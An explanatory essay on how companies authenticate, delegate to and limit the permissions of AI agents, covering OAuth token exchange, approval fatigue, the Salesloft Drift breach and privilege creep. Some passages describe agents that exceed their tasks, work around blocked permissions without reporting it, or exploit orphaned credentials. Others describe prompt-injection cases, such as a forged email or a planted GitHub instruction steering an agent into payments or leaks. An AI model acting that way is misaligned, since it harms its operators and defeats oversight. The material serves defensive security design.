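If an administrator carelessly gives a nightly reporting program's service account permission to delete records, the permission will probably go unused unless an attacker takes over the account. The mistake could go unnoticed for ten years. An AI agent chooses its tools as it works, so it may use any permission it has, and the same mistake could cause damage within a week. NIST gives the example of an agent with broad access that deletes an entire dataset.

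Prompt injection is another difference. To make a conventional invoice program misuse its permissions, an attacker usually has to steal its key or find a bug in its code.

Permissions that are reasonable individually may be dangerous in combination. Kurtz and Krawiecka point out that a series of authorised steps can lead to an outcome that nobody approved. If the invoice agent could email suppliers as well as read purchase orders, it might tell one supplier what another charges.

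Blocking an agent is also less reliable. When a conventional program loses a permission, it reports an error and stops, or at worst tries again. An agent may look for another way to finish the task. NIST warns that even a tightly restricted agent might gain more access by exploiting a vulnerability or using orphaned credentials, which still work but have no current owner. NIST cites no case of this, but if it is right, forgotten service accounts make agents more dangerous. These accounts used to be a risk mainly if an intruder found them, but now a company's own agents might find them during ordinary work.

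Other differences make agents easier to manage. The invoice agent can request a token for one payment, wait a few seconds for it, and let it expire afterwards, while a clerk would soon refuse to sign in again for every invoice. NIST says the technology for narrow, short-lived tokens already exists. Kasselman and colleagues write that credentials that renew automatically reduce the need to revoke them by hand and remove the risk of an outage because somebody forgot to renew one. A company also has little reason to fear replacing credentials if it does so every hour.

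Conventional programs can also use short-lived credentials. Agents have an advantage mostly because they are new, so a company can start with this better method instead of rewriting an old program that nobody understands. That advantage disappears if the developer starts with a static key. An agent's ability to handle frequent requests also helps little when a person has to approve each one, because the person has less patience for them.

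Agents may also make removing access less frightening. A conventional program may crash when it loses a permission. The invoice agent could report which permission it lacked and carry on with the other invoices, so the finance manager could remove a permission she doubted it needed and see what happened. But if the agent worked around the restriction without reporting it, she would wrongly conclude that it had never needed the permission.

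### A workload like any other

People who work on agent identity draw three conclusions from these similarities and differences. Kasselman and colleagues call an agent a workload, the industry's term for a running program, and apply existing standards to it. Lombardo, one of the draft's co-authors, accepts that agents choose their actions as they run, cross organisational boundaries, start and stop quickly, and attract attackers. He treats these as differences in risk. An agent still needs an identifier, credentials and permissions, which the industry has long supplied to other programs. He thinks the industry lacks a guide to combining the existing standards. He points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Snowflake already let customers' programs connect without static API keys.

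If Lombardo is right, companies that manage service accounts well will also manage agents well, and most incidents will have familiar causes such as leaked keys, shared accounts and excessive permissions. Short-lived credentials should then prevent many of these incidents.

*Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* builds on workload identity but adds that a rule letting an agent reach the payment system does not determine which payments it may make. A system outside the agent's own code therefore has to check the details of each request, such as the amount and the recipient. Careful companies already check some conventional programs this way, so the point extends the workload position more than it refutes it.

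### A third kind of actor

AEGIS (2026), a project that develops its own access rules for agents, went further in its March response to NIST, saying that agents are neither people nor service accounts. It said that an agent's identity lasts while its intentions change from task to task, and that whoever delegated the work is responsible for the agent's actions. AEGIS argues that ordinary permissions force companies to give an agent either dangerously broad access or too little to be useful. It wants systems to consider the purpose of a request as well as the identity and the action. Otsuka and colleagues argue that OAuth, an older standard designed for people using browsers, cannot govern agents that create other agents without human oversight.

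*SoulAuth* (2026) accepts that existing identity systems serve many machines well, but argues that a long-lived AI system needs a separate type of identity that survives changes to its credentials, sessions and software. On that view, companies that tie an agent's identity to any one of these will lose track of the agent when they replace that part.

On this view, a company could follow good service-account practice, giving every agent its own identity and correct permissions, and still have incidents in which an agent did something permitted for the wrong purpose. That seems likely, but AEGIS's remedy depends on how a system gets the purpose. If the invoice agent supplies it, a forged invoice that misleads the agent will mislead the system too, because the agent will truthfully report that it intends to pay an invoice. A purpose that the finance manager records in advance is harder to corrupt,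 but it may be too general to rule out much.

The gap between this position and the previous one is also narrowing. Lombardo describes a proposed extension to existing tokens that would add limits specific to an agent's task. This would meet some of the aims of AEGIS without creating a new class of actor.

### An insider who might err or be compromised

Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, compares AI models to employees with access to important systems. In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, Nadella (2026) argues that any capable actor with such access can make mistakes or come under someone else's control. He does not assume that models are malicious. Companies have long managed this risk in people by establishing who they are, limiting what they can do and keeping records. According to Neely (2026), in *Treat your AI models as insider risk*, Nadella told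 an audience in Sydney in November that each agent and model needs its own identity, permissions and audit trail.

Nadella proposes seven principles. Some are familiar from ordinary security, such as independent control over access, continuous testing and prompt disclosure of failures. Others follow more directly from distrust of the model. No model should check its own work or control the evidence about its behaviour, every significant action should leave a record that nobody can alter, and an authorised person should always be able to stop a model mid-task. Microsoft sells tools for managing agents, so Nadella also has a commercial interest in this view.

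If the insider position is right, serious incidents would occur even where the identity, permissions and purpose were all in order when the task began. An agent's own report of what it did would also sometimes be wrong, so companies that depend on it would discover problems late. Tidy account management would limit the damage from these incidents but not prevent them.

The comparison with employees is imperfect. A clerk who steals from the company risks losing her job and perhaps going to prison, but it is unclear what would deter an agent. People also make different mistakes from one another, so a forged invoice that fools one clerk may not fool the next. If a hundred copies of the invoice agent all run on the same model, an invoice that fools one may well fool them all.

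The three positions are partly compatible, since a company could issue workload credentials to an agent, record its purpose and still prepare for it to misbehave. They differ over which incidents to expect. Investigators could test them by recording whether the agent's credentials and permissions were correct at the time of each incident. If most incidents involved incorrect credentials or permissions, better account management is the most urgent need. Otherwise, experience with service accounts is a poor guide to the worst risks.

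## How a person's authority passes to an agent

Whether an agent had the right permissions during an incident depends partly on whose permissions it was using. The invoice agent might schedule a payment because the company assigned it that job, or because the clerk asked it to pay one invoice for her. The payment looks the same either way, but an agent working for the clerk should not be able to do anything she could not do herself.

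### Delegation and impersonation

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) distinguishes two ways for one party to use another's rights. If the agent impersonates the clerk, the payment system cannot distinguish it from her. If she delegates to it, the agent keeps its own identity, and the payment system can identify it as acting for her. An agent acting on its own authority does neither, so the payment system identifies only the agent, whose permissions come from the company.

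An agent can impersonate the clerk without her password. An authorization server can issue the agent a token that identifies only the clerk and allows one payment in the next five minutes. This is much safer than lending the agent her login, but the records will still show that she made the payment. If the payment was a mistake, she will have trouble proving that the mistake wasn't hers.

### Two ways to obtain a token

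When a user delegates to an agent, Kasselman and colleagues recommend an OAuth flow called the authorization code grant. For the invoice agent it would work like this:

1. The agent sends the clerk's browser to the company's authorization server with a request for permission to schedule payments.
2. The clerk signs in there, preferably with a method that fake websites cannot intercept, such as a passkey, and approves the request.
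3. The server sends her browser back to the agent with a code.
4. The agent sends the code to the server and proves its own identity with its private key.
5. The server issues an access token, which the agent presents to the payment system.

The clerk and the agent authenticate separately, so a thief who intercepts the code cannot exchange it for a token without the agent's key.

For work that no user has requested, the agent can use the client credentials grant, which needs only the last two steps and no authorization code. The agent authenticates itself and asks for a token, and the server checks the request against the company's policy. This suits a nightly run, when nobody is available to approve requests. The human decision was made weeks earlier, when someone set the agent's permissions.

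### The fields that identify user and agent

Many access tokens are signed blocks of text that the receiving system can read for itself. If the clerk delegates to the invoice agent, a simplified token might look like this once decoded:

```
{
  "iss": "company-login-service",
  "aud": "payment-system",
  "sub": "clerk",
  "client_id": "invoice-agent",
  "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent" },
  "scope": "payments.schedule",
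  "exp": 1796655600
}
```

The "sub" (subject) field identifies the clerk, on whose behalf the agent is acting. The "client_id" field identifies the agent that asked for the token. Kasselman and colleagues rely on these two fields and require the receiving system to consider both. The "act" (actor) field, from the token exchange standard, also identifies the agent. It is redundant here but useful when several agents are involved. The remaining fields give the issuer, the system the token is for, the permitted action and the expiry time, 3 p.m. UTC on 7 December 2026.

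The token would identify only its subject, which would be "invoice-agent" if the agent were acting on its own authority and the clerk if the agent were impersonating the clerk. None of these tokens would show which invoice the agent is paying or the amount.

### The intersection rule

An agent acting for a user should be able to do something only if the user may do it, the agent may do it, and the grant covers it. If U, A and G are the sets of actions that these three allow, then:

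effective permission = U ∩ A ∩ G

Suppose the clerk may schedule payments of up to $15,000 and the agent may schedule payments of up to $20,000. The clerk has given the agent permission only to schedule payments.

| Action | Clerk may | Agent may | Grant covers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule a payment of $4,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allow |
| Schedule a payment of $18,000 | No | Yes | Yes | Refuse |
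| Look up a purchase order | Yes | Yes | No | Refuse |
| Change a supplier's address | Yes | No | No | Refuse |

In *Overlaying Governance*, Ibrahim and Li (2026) build a version of this rule into software that checks access. In their example, Bob delegates to an agent for one hour, and the agent has an active session in the engineering department. The agent can open a folder only if Bob may view the folder, his delegation covers it, and the session is in the right department. When the hour ends or somebody removes the session, the agent loses access.

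A token's contents don't change after it is issued. If a clerk loses her payment permission at 9:10, a token issued at 9:00 won't reflect that, so the payment system has to look up her current permissions as well as read the token.

Because the rule applies to each action separately, it does not prevent harmful combinations. In an example from *Bounded Agents* (2026), a token that allows an agent to read documents and send email also lets it email a confidential document to an outsider.

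### One agent serving several users

Suppose the company lets department heads ask the invoice agent about spending. The agent reads the purchasing database with its own permission, which covers every department. The head of marketing asks what the legal department pays its outside lawyers. She cannot open the legal department's purchase orders herself. But the database receives a valid request from "invoice-agent", so it returns the orders, and the agent gives her the figures.

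This is a case of the confused deputy problem, in which a program with broad authority uses it for someone who lacks it. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, explain that such a program cannot determine which of its authorities applies to the request.

To keep each department's figures private, the agent can obtain a token on behalf of whoever is asking. When the head of marketing asks, the database treats her as the subject and applies her permissions, which do not include the legal department's orders. This is more reliable than instructing the model to keep the figures private, because models do not always follow instructions. Surapani and colleagues regard the model's own restraint as only a first filter.

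This works only if the database has separate permissions for each user. The agent also has to keep each user's data separate after retrieving it. If it wrote the lawyers' fees in its notes while helping the head of the legal department, it could repeat them to marketing without querying the database.

Someone other than a user can also confuse the deputy. In an example from Surapani and colleagues, a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one of the emails contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes this request to a finance agent without mentioning that the task was read-only. The finance agent has a valid credential, so the payment goes through. A read-only token would have prevented this, but it would not stop the company's own invoice agent from paying a forged invoice, because that payment would satisfy all three parts of the intersection rule.

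### A chain of three agents

Agents can also delegate to other agents. Suppose the clerk asks the invoice agent to sort out a disputed invoice. It asks a matching agent to compare the invoice with the order, and the matching agent asks a records agent for the delivery notes. The invoice agent needs to read orders and schedule a payment. The matching agent needs to read only this order and its deliveries, and the records agent needs only the delivery notes. Narrowing authority at each step to what the next agent needs is called attenuation. It means that an attacker who takes over the records agent gets little beyond some delivery notes.

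The agents could pass the same token down the chain, but then all three would have the same permissions. Token exchange avoids this. The matching agent sends the authorization server the token it received, which identifies the clerk, together with one that identifies itself, and asks for a new token that covers only this order and its deliveries. The records agent then does the same for the delivery notes. Its token would include these fields:

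```
{
  "sub": "clerk",
  "scope": "deliveries.read",
  "act": {
    "sub": "records-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "matching-agent",
      "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent" }
    }
  }
}
```

The outermost actor is the agent now making the request, and the innermost is the first agent in the chain. According to Jones and colleagues, the earlier actors are "informational only", and the receiving system must ignore them when it decides whether to grant access. Even if the company knows that an attacker controls one of these earlier agents, the standard does not let the database refuse the token for listing that agent.

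The standard does not guarantee attenuation either. The authorization server's own policy determines whether it issues a narrower token. *Bounded Agents* notes that recording a delegation chain "is not the same as attenuating it". Under a careless policy, the records agent could receive a token that lists every agent correctly but also permits it to schedule payments. Each exchange also creates a largely independent token, which makes it harder to cancel authority along a chain.

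### Transaction tokens and cross-domain grants

The payment system may consist of several programs, such as a fraud check, a ledger and a connection to the bank. If they pass the agent's access token among themselves, it may end up in a log file, where an attacker could find it and use it to order a larger payment. Kasselman and colleagues recommend exchanging the access token for a transaction token, which contains the details of one transaction, including the amount. Nobody can use the transaction token for a different transaction or amount, and it usually expires soon.

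The company's tokens will not work on a supplier's website, because the supplier has its own authorization server. If that server trusts the company's, the agent can exchange its token at the company's server for a signed grant and present the grant to the supplier's server, which issues a token for the website. A related method suits a company whose employees use many online services that all trust the same login provider. It lets the agent get a token for another service without making the clerk sign in again.

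These methods carry authority across the boundary, but the two companies may describe it differently. For example, "orders.read" might cover prices at one company but not at the other. Otsuka and colleagues point out that systems lack a shared vocabulary for comparing scopes, so a server cannot automatically check that authority has narrowed from one step to the next.

### What a token proves at the third hop

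In April 2026, Otsuka and colleagues concluded that no deployed protocol can cryptographically prove which human authorised which agent to take which action at the third or fourth hop (handover) in a chain. The records agent is at the third hop, and its token appears to be a counterexample because it lists the clerk and all three agents, and the authorization server can sign it.

But the signature proves only that the server recorded this chain. The agents have not signed the list, so anyone relying on it has to trust the server. That is reasonable inside a company that runs the server itself, but less so between companies. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) notes that the standard has no common rules for preserving, extending, disclosing or checking the chain across successive exchanges. *OAuth Actor Profile for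 Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) adds that there is no consistent way to represent the actors across token types. A second company's server could therefore leave the first company's agents off the list without breaking the standard.

The token is also weak evidence of what the records agent did. It shows that the agent was allowed to read delivery notes, but not which ones it read. The clerk asked for help with a dispute and may never have thought about delivery notes.

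The finding therefore holds if "prove" means giving an outsider convincing evidence that a person authorised a specific action. It is less serious for a company with one authorization server, which can already keep a good record of the people and agents involved. A survey of about 80 sources could also have missed private systems. But in September, Surapani and colleagues still described token chains designed for agents as early proposals. Many companies do not keep even the records that today's standards allow. Otsuka and colleagues cite a survey by the software vendor Gravitee in which only 24.4% of organisations reported full visibility into how their agents communicate with one another.

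### Proposed remedies

A thief who steals the matching agent's key might try to pass on more authority than the agent has, invent a delegation that never took place, or use a genuine permission for the wrong purpose. Different proposals address different parts of this problem.

*Authenticated Delegation* (2025), by South and co-authors, extends OAuth so that companies can keep their existing login systems. According to Saavedra Martinez's *Interoperable Architecture for Digital Identity Delegation for AI Agents with Blockchain Integration* (2026), the proposal adds credentials for agents and a delegation token that links an agent to a person and sets the scope and duration of the agent's authority. Ibrahim and Li object that this treats delegation mainly as a matter of issuing and checking credentials and does not deal with agents that delegate to other agents. They would keep a live graph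 of who has delegated to whom and check it at every request, so that removing one link ends the access that depends on it. However, every agent must be able to reach a central service that it trusts, which is easier to arrange within one company than among unrelated parties.

Several proposals try to make it impossible for an agent to pass on more authority than it has. In *AGENTCAP* (2026), each agent signs the token it gives to the next, and a request for wider authority is malformed, so a policy cannot approve it by mistake. The receiving system works back from the last token to the first and checks every signature and limit. An administrator can also set a maximum length for the chain. Saavedra Martinez's Delegation Grants must also narrow at each step. *InterSAGE* (2026) aims to reduce the computation this check requires. It contrasts its method with the Agent Identity Protocol, in which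 the receiving system has to evaluate a set of rules for every hop. InterSAGE fixes an agent's outer limits when it issues the agent's identity, so each later check needs only a set intersection and a signature. Under any of these proposals, the thief could still use the matching agent's authority but could not expand it.

A thief might also invent a delegation, for example by claiming that the invoice agent had asked for some confidential orders. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) compares ways of recording delegations between organisations. If only the receiving side signs the record, a thief with that side's key can add a false link, but if both sides have to sign, the thief needs the other side's key as well. *HDP* (2026) focuses on the link to the human. Its tokens record the person and the scope she declared, and each agent in the chain adds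 a signed entry. According to *InterSAGE*, this establishes where the authority came from but does not ensure that it narrows throughout the chain.

*Binding Biometrics with AI Agent Identifiers for Delegation of Authority* (Benjamin, Jain and Nandakumar, 2026) proposes tying the authority to the clerk's face. When she delegates, software combines a fresh face scan with the agent's identifier and scope to make a token, which the identity provider can unlock only with her stored face data. In one test, the method accepted 96% of genuine matches and no false ones. Agents that join the task later need another scan from her. Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that this is inefficient and suggest requiring it only for critical tasks.

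Using a genuine permission for the wrong purpose is the hardest abuse to prevent. Tokens in *SentinelAgent* (2026) contain the permitted actions and a description of the intended task, stored as text and as a list of numbers representing its meaning. The description could help catch a records agent that is supposed to check deliveries but starts reading salaries. Like the purpose check proposed in AEGIS, it would not catch a forged invoice.

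The extensions to OAuth will probably be the easiest to adopt, since many companies already run OAuth servers. Prasad and colleagues offer six profiles for recording chains. Some profiles disclose only part of the chain to the recipient, which is useful for a company that doesn't want its suppliers to learn how its agents work together.

### From a mission to a scope

All these methods need a scope to start from, but the clerk will probably give the agent a sentence, such as "Pay this week's invoices from our regular suppliers". Kasselman and colleagues call such a task a mission, and leave the question of how to turn it into permissions outside their draft. Surapani and colleagues call the machine-readable counterpart an authorization envelope. For this mission it might read:

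- Operation: schedule payments
- Invoices: received from 30 November to 4 December
- Recipients: the 41 suppliers that the company has paid at least three times this year
- Limit: $60,000 in total
- Expiry: 6 p.m. on Friday
- Further delegation: none

The clerk did not make most of these decisions. She might have meant the invoices due this week when she said "this week's invoices", or counted a supplier as regular only after ten payments. An ordinary OAuth scope such as "payments.schedule" leaves out the dates, suppliers and total, so it avoids these questions. A newer extension, Rich Authorization Requests, can include these details, but somebody still has to supply them.

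If the agent's own model fills in the envelope, the agent is in effect setting its own limits. Surapani and colleagues describe a separate system, PAuth, that derives narrow permissions from parts of a written task. They warn that the parts can be ambiguous and that a manipulated prompt may include more than the user intended. South and co-authors want the translation to produce settings that a person can review. That seems sensible because the clerk could quickly check six lines and would notice a total of $600,000.

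Even with an accurate envelope, an agent may do more than the user wanted. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of people who work with software, several participants described agents that stayed inside the workspace they were allowed but did more than they were asked.

### Human approval

One way to close this gap is to have the agent ask the clerk before it pays. She may know that the supplier agreed on the phone to withdraw the invoice, which could not have been written into any scope in advance. Kasselman and colleagues describe a method in which the authorization server sends a request to her phone. They say that her approval has to lead to a grant from the server, and that clicking "yes" in the agent's own window is not enough. Without that grant, the payment system would have only the agent's claim that she had agreed.

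The agent might also do something other than what she approved. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026), a white paper by the company ChainIT about its own product, proposes linking each approval to a code computed from the payment's details. Changing the recipient or the amount changes the code, so the approval no longer applies. This ensures that the payment matches her approval, but the company would still pay a forged invoice if she approved it.

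The clerk may not have enough information to spot the forgery. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. A request to pay a familiar supplier $4,200 looks harmless unless the clerk knows that the supplier's bank details changed yesterday.

The main objection is approval fatigue, which NIST warned about. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and users' files, and finds that problems with users' review of the agents' actions contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the requests were uninformative, for example showing a short command that ran a long hidden script. Reports of trouble overrepresent failures, so these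 figures do not show how often approval works.

An experiment suggests that fatigue is not the only reason people approve actions that go beyond an agent's task. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), some participants wrote rules in advance for what an agent could do and when it had to ask. Agents working under these rules carried out 148 actions that went beyond their tasks, and participants had approved 133 of them. These participants saw fewer requests for such actions than those in the other groups but approved a larger share, and the rules gave weaker protection than ordinary approval requests. The comparison is imperfect, because they saw requests only for the kinds of action they had chosen to review. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that people will judge well if they are asked less often.

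*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares several replies to the objection. One is to let the agent act freely in a sandbox, a closed environment where mistakes do little harm. Anthropic reports that sandboxing reduced approval requests in its programming tool, Claude Code, by 84%. Sandboxing works only if someone has set up the sandbox correctly, and it is of little use for real payments, which have to leave the sandbox to take effect.

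Another approach is to have the clerk approve a whole plan at once, such as a list of forty payments with new suppliers and changed bank details at the top. An unusual payment is easier to notice in a list than in forty separate requests. But an agent's plans change as it reads new information. If a later email leads it to add a forty-first payment, the earlier approval should not cover it, so the payment system has to block any payment that isn't on the approved list.

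The company could also require approval only when the risk is high. Surapani and colleagues would let agents use narrow tokens for low-risk reading, have the receiving system check medium-risk actions, and require a person's approval for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. This would still require too many approvals for the invoice agent, since most of its work is payments. It would be better for the clerk to approve only payments to new suppliers or changed bank accounts, where fraud is more likely and she has something specific to check. Otsuka and colleagues doubt that approval by phone can keep up with agents. Their objection is strong if the clerk must approve everything, but weaker if she approves three payments a day.

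### The Salesloft Drift breach

An approval can also remain in force long after the person who gave it has stopped thinking about it. Drift, an AI chatbot from the sales software company Salesloft, could use OAuth tokens to connect to a customer's account at Salesforce, where many companies keep records about their own customers. SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) explains that customers saw an approved app, but Salesloft kept the tokens in its own cloud environment. Anyone who broke in there could also get into the customers' Salesforce accounts.

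Salesloft described the attack in a statement based on an investigation by Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google. In a passage quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, the company says attackers got into its account on GitHub, a service for storing code, downloaded material and added a guest user. The investigation found that they explored Salesloft's systems between March and June 2025. They then entered Drift's cloud environment and took its customers' tokens. CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had not explained how they got into the GitHub account.

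Between 8 and 18 August the attackers used the tokens to take data from the Salesforce accounts of more than 700 organisations, according to SC Media's *Cloudflare, Palo Alto Networks affected by Salesloft Drift attack campaign*. The tokens were valid, so the attackers did not have to exploit a flaw in Salesforce's core platform. Google's investigators, Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), published a warning on 26 August in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*. Two days later they reported that the attackers had also taken tokens for Drift's email connection, and advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

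Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, learned on 23 August that it was one of the victims of the breach (Cloudflare, 2025). The attackers had reached its customer support records, some of which contained further credentials. Cloudflare searched the stolen data and found 104 of its API tokens. It saw no suspicious use of them but replaced them all. Cloudflare accepted responsibility for its choice of tools, and Decipher's *Cloudflare Details Salesloft Drift Breach* (2025) reports that it introduced new rules for replacing the credentials of outside services.

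The thieves used the chatbot's tokens directly, so the attack did not depend on any mistake by the chatbot. Human approval did not stop them, because the customers had already approved the connection and the thieves needed no new approval. Narrower scopes, such as ones that excluded support records, would have limited the theft. Tokens that work only with a matching private key would have been useless to the thieves, unless Salesloft had stored the keys with the tokens.

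## Why permissions accumulate

Like the approvals that Drift's customers gave, most permissions stay in force after the reason for granting them has gone.

### Permissions held and permissions needed

Let H be the set of permissions an identity holds and N the set its work needs. Its excess is everything in H that is not in N:

excess = H − N

Privilege creep is the growth of this excess over time. Suppose the invoice agent starts with exactly the permissions it needs. In January the company takes on a Canadian supplier, so the developer lets the agent read a table of exchange rates. In March the developer lets it edit purchase orders for a week, to correct a batch with the wrong supplier codes, and forgets to withdraw the permission. In June the company drops the Canadian supplier, so the agent no longer needs the exchange rates. It now has two excess permissions, although nobody changed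 its account in June.

Some access is excessive from the start, which is different from creep. Yeboah-Duako and Datta (2026), in *Permissions on the Loose*, compared the code of 789 open-source cloud applications with the permissions their developers had written for them. On average, the applications held about 419 permissions and needed fewer than two. Fewer than half of them held any excess, so the high average comes from some very large grants. Many of these grants came from wildcards, which cover every action of a certain kind. For example, "s3:\*" grants all 106 actions in Amazon's storage service.

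Permission creep is also unintended, unlike escalation, in which an attacker, or an agent trying to finish a task, deliberately seeks more access. Careful setup can prevent excess permissions at the start, but it does nothing about permissions that later stop being appropriate.

The size of the excess depends on the period over which one measures need. *SkillScope* (2026) notes that the same action can be legitimate in one task and over-privileged in another. If the invoice agent reads last year's orders only in December, its permission to read them is needed over the year but excess on most days. This makes many published figures hard to interpret. For example, *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a Microsoft analysis in which identities used only 1% of their permissions, but some of the other 99% may have been for emergencies.

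### Why people grant more than they remove

If the invoice agent lacks a permission it needs, a payment fails and the developer hears about it that morning, but a permission it doesn't need causes no such failure. Shen, Shan and Zhou explain in *Multiview* that users report denied access but rarely notice or complain about excessive access, which may come to light only after an attack. People therefore add missing permissions within hours and leave unneeded ones in place for years.

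Fixing access problems also adds excess permissions. An administrator with a broken system wants it working again, and a broad grant is the surest way to do that. Shen and colleagues report that in 38.1% of the cases studied in *How Do System Administrators Resolve Access-Denied Issues in the Real World?* (Xu, Naing and colleagues, 2017), the fix introduced a security mistake. They also describe an online question about a web server that refused a legitimate request, where the most popular answer was to turn off the server's access control entirely. In their own experiment, 20 people, about half of them professionals, tried to solve five real access problems. Of the fixes they made without help, 44% were insecure, compared with 2% of those made with a tool that listed alternative fixes and showed what else each would allow. This suggests that many administrators grant too much access because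 they can't see the consequences, not because they don't care.

Temporary exceptions also cause permissions to accumulate, because nothing fails when an exception stays in place past the day it should end. *Real Life Challenges in Access-control Management* (Bauer, Cranor and colleagues, 2009) is based on interviews with 13 people who managed access to buildings or files at five organisations. Often one person decided who should have access and another made the change. The people making changes had trouble finding out what to change and when, and the people deciding could see little or nothing of what was currently in force. One network administrator said his memory was his organisation's most complete documentation. Most of the interviews concerned doors and keys, and none took place at a for-profit company. But the same split exists in the invoice example, where the finance manager knows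 when the Canadian supplier has gone and the developer knows that the agent can read exchange rates.

Bauer and colleagues also describe a case of leftover access at the French bank Société Générale. An employee who moved from monitoring trades to making them kept his access rights from the first job. He used them, together with what he had learned there, to trade far beyond his limits, and the bank reported a loss of $7.2 billion in 2008.

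Copying a role passes its excess permissions to another identity. The quickest way to set up an agent for staff expenses is to give it the invoice agent's role, but that role includes the forgotten permission to edit purchase orders, so the new agent starts with a permission it doesn't need. Sharing a role has a similar effect. In Yeboah-Duako and Datta's data, applications that used one policy for all their functions had an average overprivilege ratio of 96, against 3.6 for those with a separate policy for each function. A shared role can also gain permissions without the customer doing anything. In December 2021 Amazon accidentally added permission to read stored files to a ready-made policy for its support service, which was meant to have access only to information about the files.

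Companies use access reviews to catch unneeded permissions. Every quarter, for example, the finance manager receives a list of the agent's permissions and has to confirm or remove each one. But like the developer, she wants to avoid breaking anything, and she may not understand a label such as "orders.write", so she will probably approve the whole list. The company then has a record that somebody checked the permission to edit orders, so people are less likely to question it later.

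*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says many non-human identities receive standing permissions that nobody ever reviews, and recommends reviewing those permissions on the same cycle as employees' access. That would help only if reviewers could tell which permissions an agent needs.

### A simple model of the excess

A small model shows how much depends on the rate of removal. Let E be the number of unneeded permissions held by all the finance department's programs. Each month u more permissions fall out of use, and the department removes a fraction r of those that were already unneeded:

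E next month = E + u − rE

The total stops changing when removals equal additions, so that rE = u, or E = u/r. If two permissions fall out of use each month and the department removes 2% of the unneeded ones, the excess settles at 2/0.02 = 100. If it removes half of them, the excess settles at 2/0.5 = 4. Starting from zero, the excess grows as follows:

| Share removed each month | After 1 year | After 5 years | Eventually |
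|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 22 | 70 | 100 |
| 10% | 14 | 20 | 20 |
| 50% | 4 | 4 | 4 |

At the lowest rate, the problem looks manageable for the first year and takes decades to reach its full size. A one-off clean-up doesn't solve it. If the department deleted all 100 unneeded permissions but went back to removing 2% a month, it would have 22 new ones a year later.

The numbers are invented, and the model leaves out a lot. It counts a permission to read a price list the same as a permission to change bank details. It also gives every unneeded permission the same chance of being removed, whereas administrators will remove the obvious ones first and leave those that nobody understands. In practice, r would probably fall over time, and the excess would be larger than the model predicts.

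### A year in one Azure tenant

Most studies of permissions cover a single moment, so they can't show whether excess permissions built up over time or were there from the start. *Privilege Risk Evolution for Non-Human Identities* (Parisel, 2026) follows a large organisation's tenant, its separate area within Microsoft's Azure cloud, through roughly 100 snapshots over about a year. About 11,000 non-human identities held permissions at the start, and some 20,000 more appeared or became active again later.

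Parisel gave two identities the same profile if they held the same roles at the same level of the tenant, such as a subscription or a resource group. When identities with different profiles came to share one, Parisel joined those profiles into a "lineage". At the end of the year, 88.7% of lineages still consisted of a single profile, so changes in roles were confined to a small minority. Of about 12,000 newer identities with a long enough record, 99.2% came to share a profile with an identity from the original group, nearly all by the first snapshot in which they appeared. Administrators copying roles or using templates would produce this pattern, though a copied role isn't necessarily excessive.

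In the other lineages, Parisel looked for loops, where permissions change and later return to an earlier state. Parisel calls a loop an oscillator if every change in it also happens in reverse, and a ratchet if at least one change is never directly reversed. For example, an identity might go straight from Reader to Owner, which gives full control, but return to Reader only through an intermediate role. In the largest of these lineages, 132 of about 1,200 identities showed a ratchet in at least three of the 21 lengths of time Parisel examined, and the most persistent showed it in 18. A lineage of about 20 identities had five ratchets, and another of similar size had none.

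Access reviews can miss these loops. A reviewer who checks on a day when the identity is a Reader will rate it as harmless, even if it regularly becomes an Owner. Parisel sensibly recommends rating the identity by the most powerful role in its loop.

But a ratchet in this sense differs from creep, because the permissions eventually return to where they started and the one-way change need not increase them. The five ratchets in the small lineage all have the code 1/30, Parisel's notation for one-way changes between profiles with equal risk scores, so none of those five identities became more powerful by that measure.

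Parisel also tested whether a short record could predict which ratchets would persist over longer periods. In the largest lineage, a record of 15 snapshots produced 93 correct alarms and 6 false ones. Records of 18 and 21 snapshots produced 94 and 95 correct alarms and no false ones. Not counting borderline cases, the method missed 29% of the persistent ratchets with the shortest record and 19% with the longest.

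The lack of false alarms is limited evidence of accuracy, because all the periods end on the same date, so each longer one contains the short record and usually the same loop. Parisel held back no later data for testing and acknowledges that accuracy on new data would probably be lower. Nobody has checked whether the ratchets led to security incidents, or whether other tenants have similar patterns.

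A larger limitation for measuring creep is that the study tracks the permissions identities held, not those they needed or used. If a program in one of the unchanging lineages became useless in February, everything it held from then on was excess. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that one organisation rarely changed the roles of its non-human identities, but it can't establish how much excess they had or whether it grew.

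### When nobody can list what an agent needs

Yeboah-Duako and Datta could work out N from each program's code. That isn't possible for a general-purpose agent, so administrators tend to grant whatever any likely task might require. Parkinson and colleagues give the example of a programming agent connected to GitHub through a common type of token. The agent can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can change things, in every repository its user can reach. It needs two read-only tools to summarise the open issues in one repository. Security researchers reported in 2025 that a malicious instruction in a public repository could steer such an agent into publishing the user's private repositories. A token limited to reading the public repository would have prevented this, but the user's next task might be to fix some code, which that token wouldn't allow.

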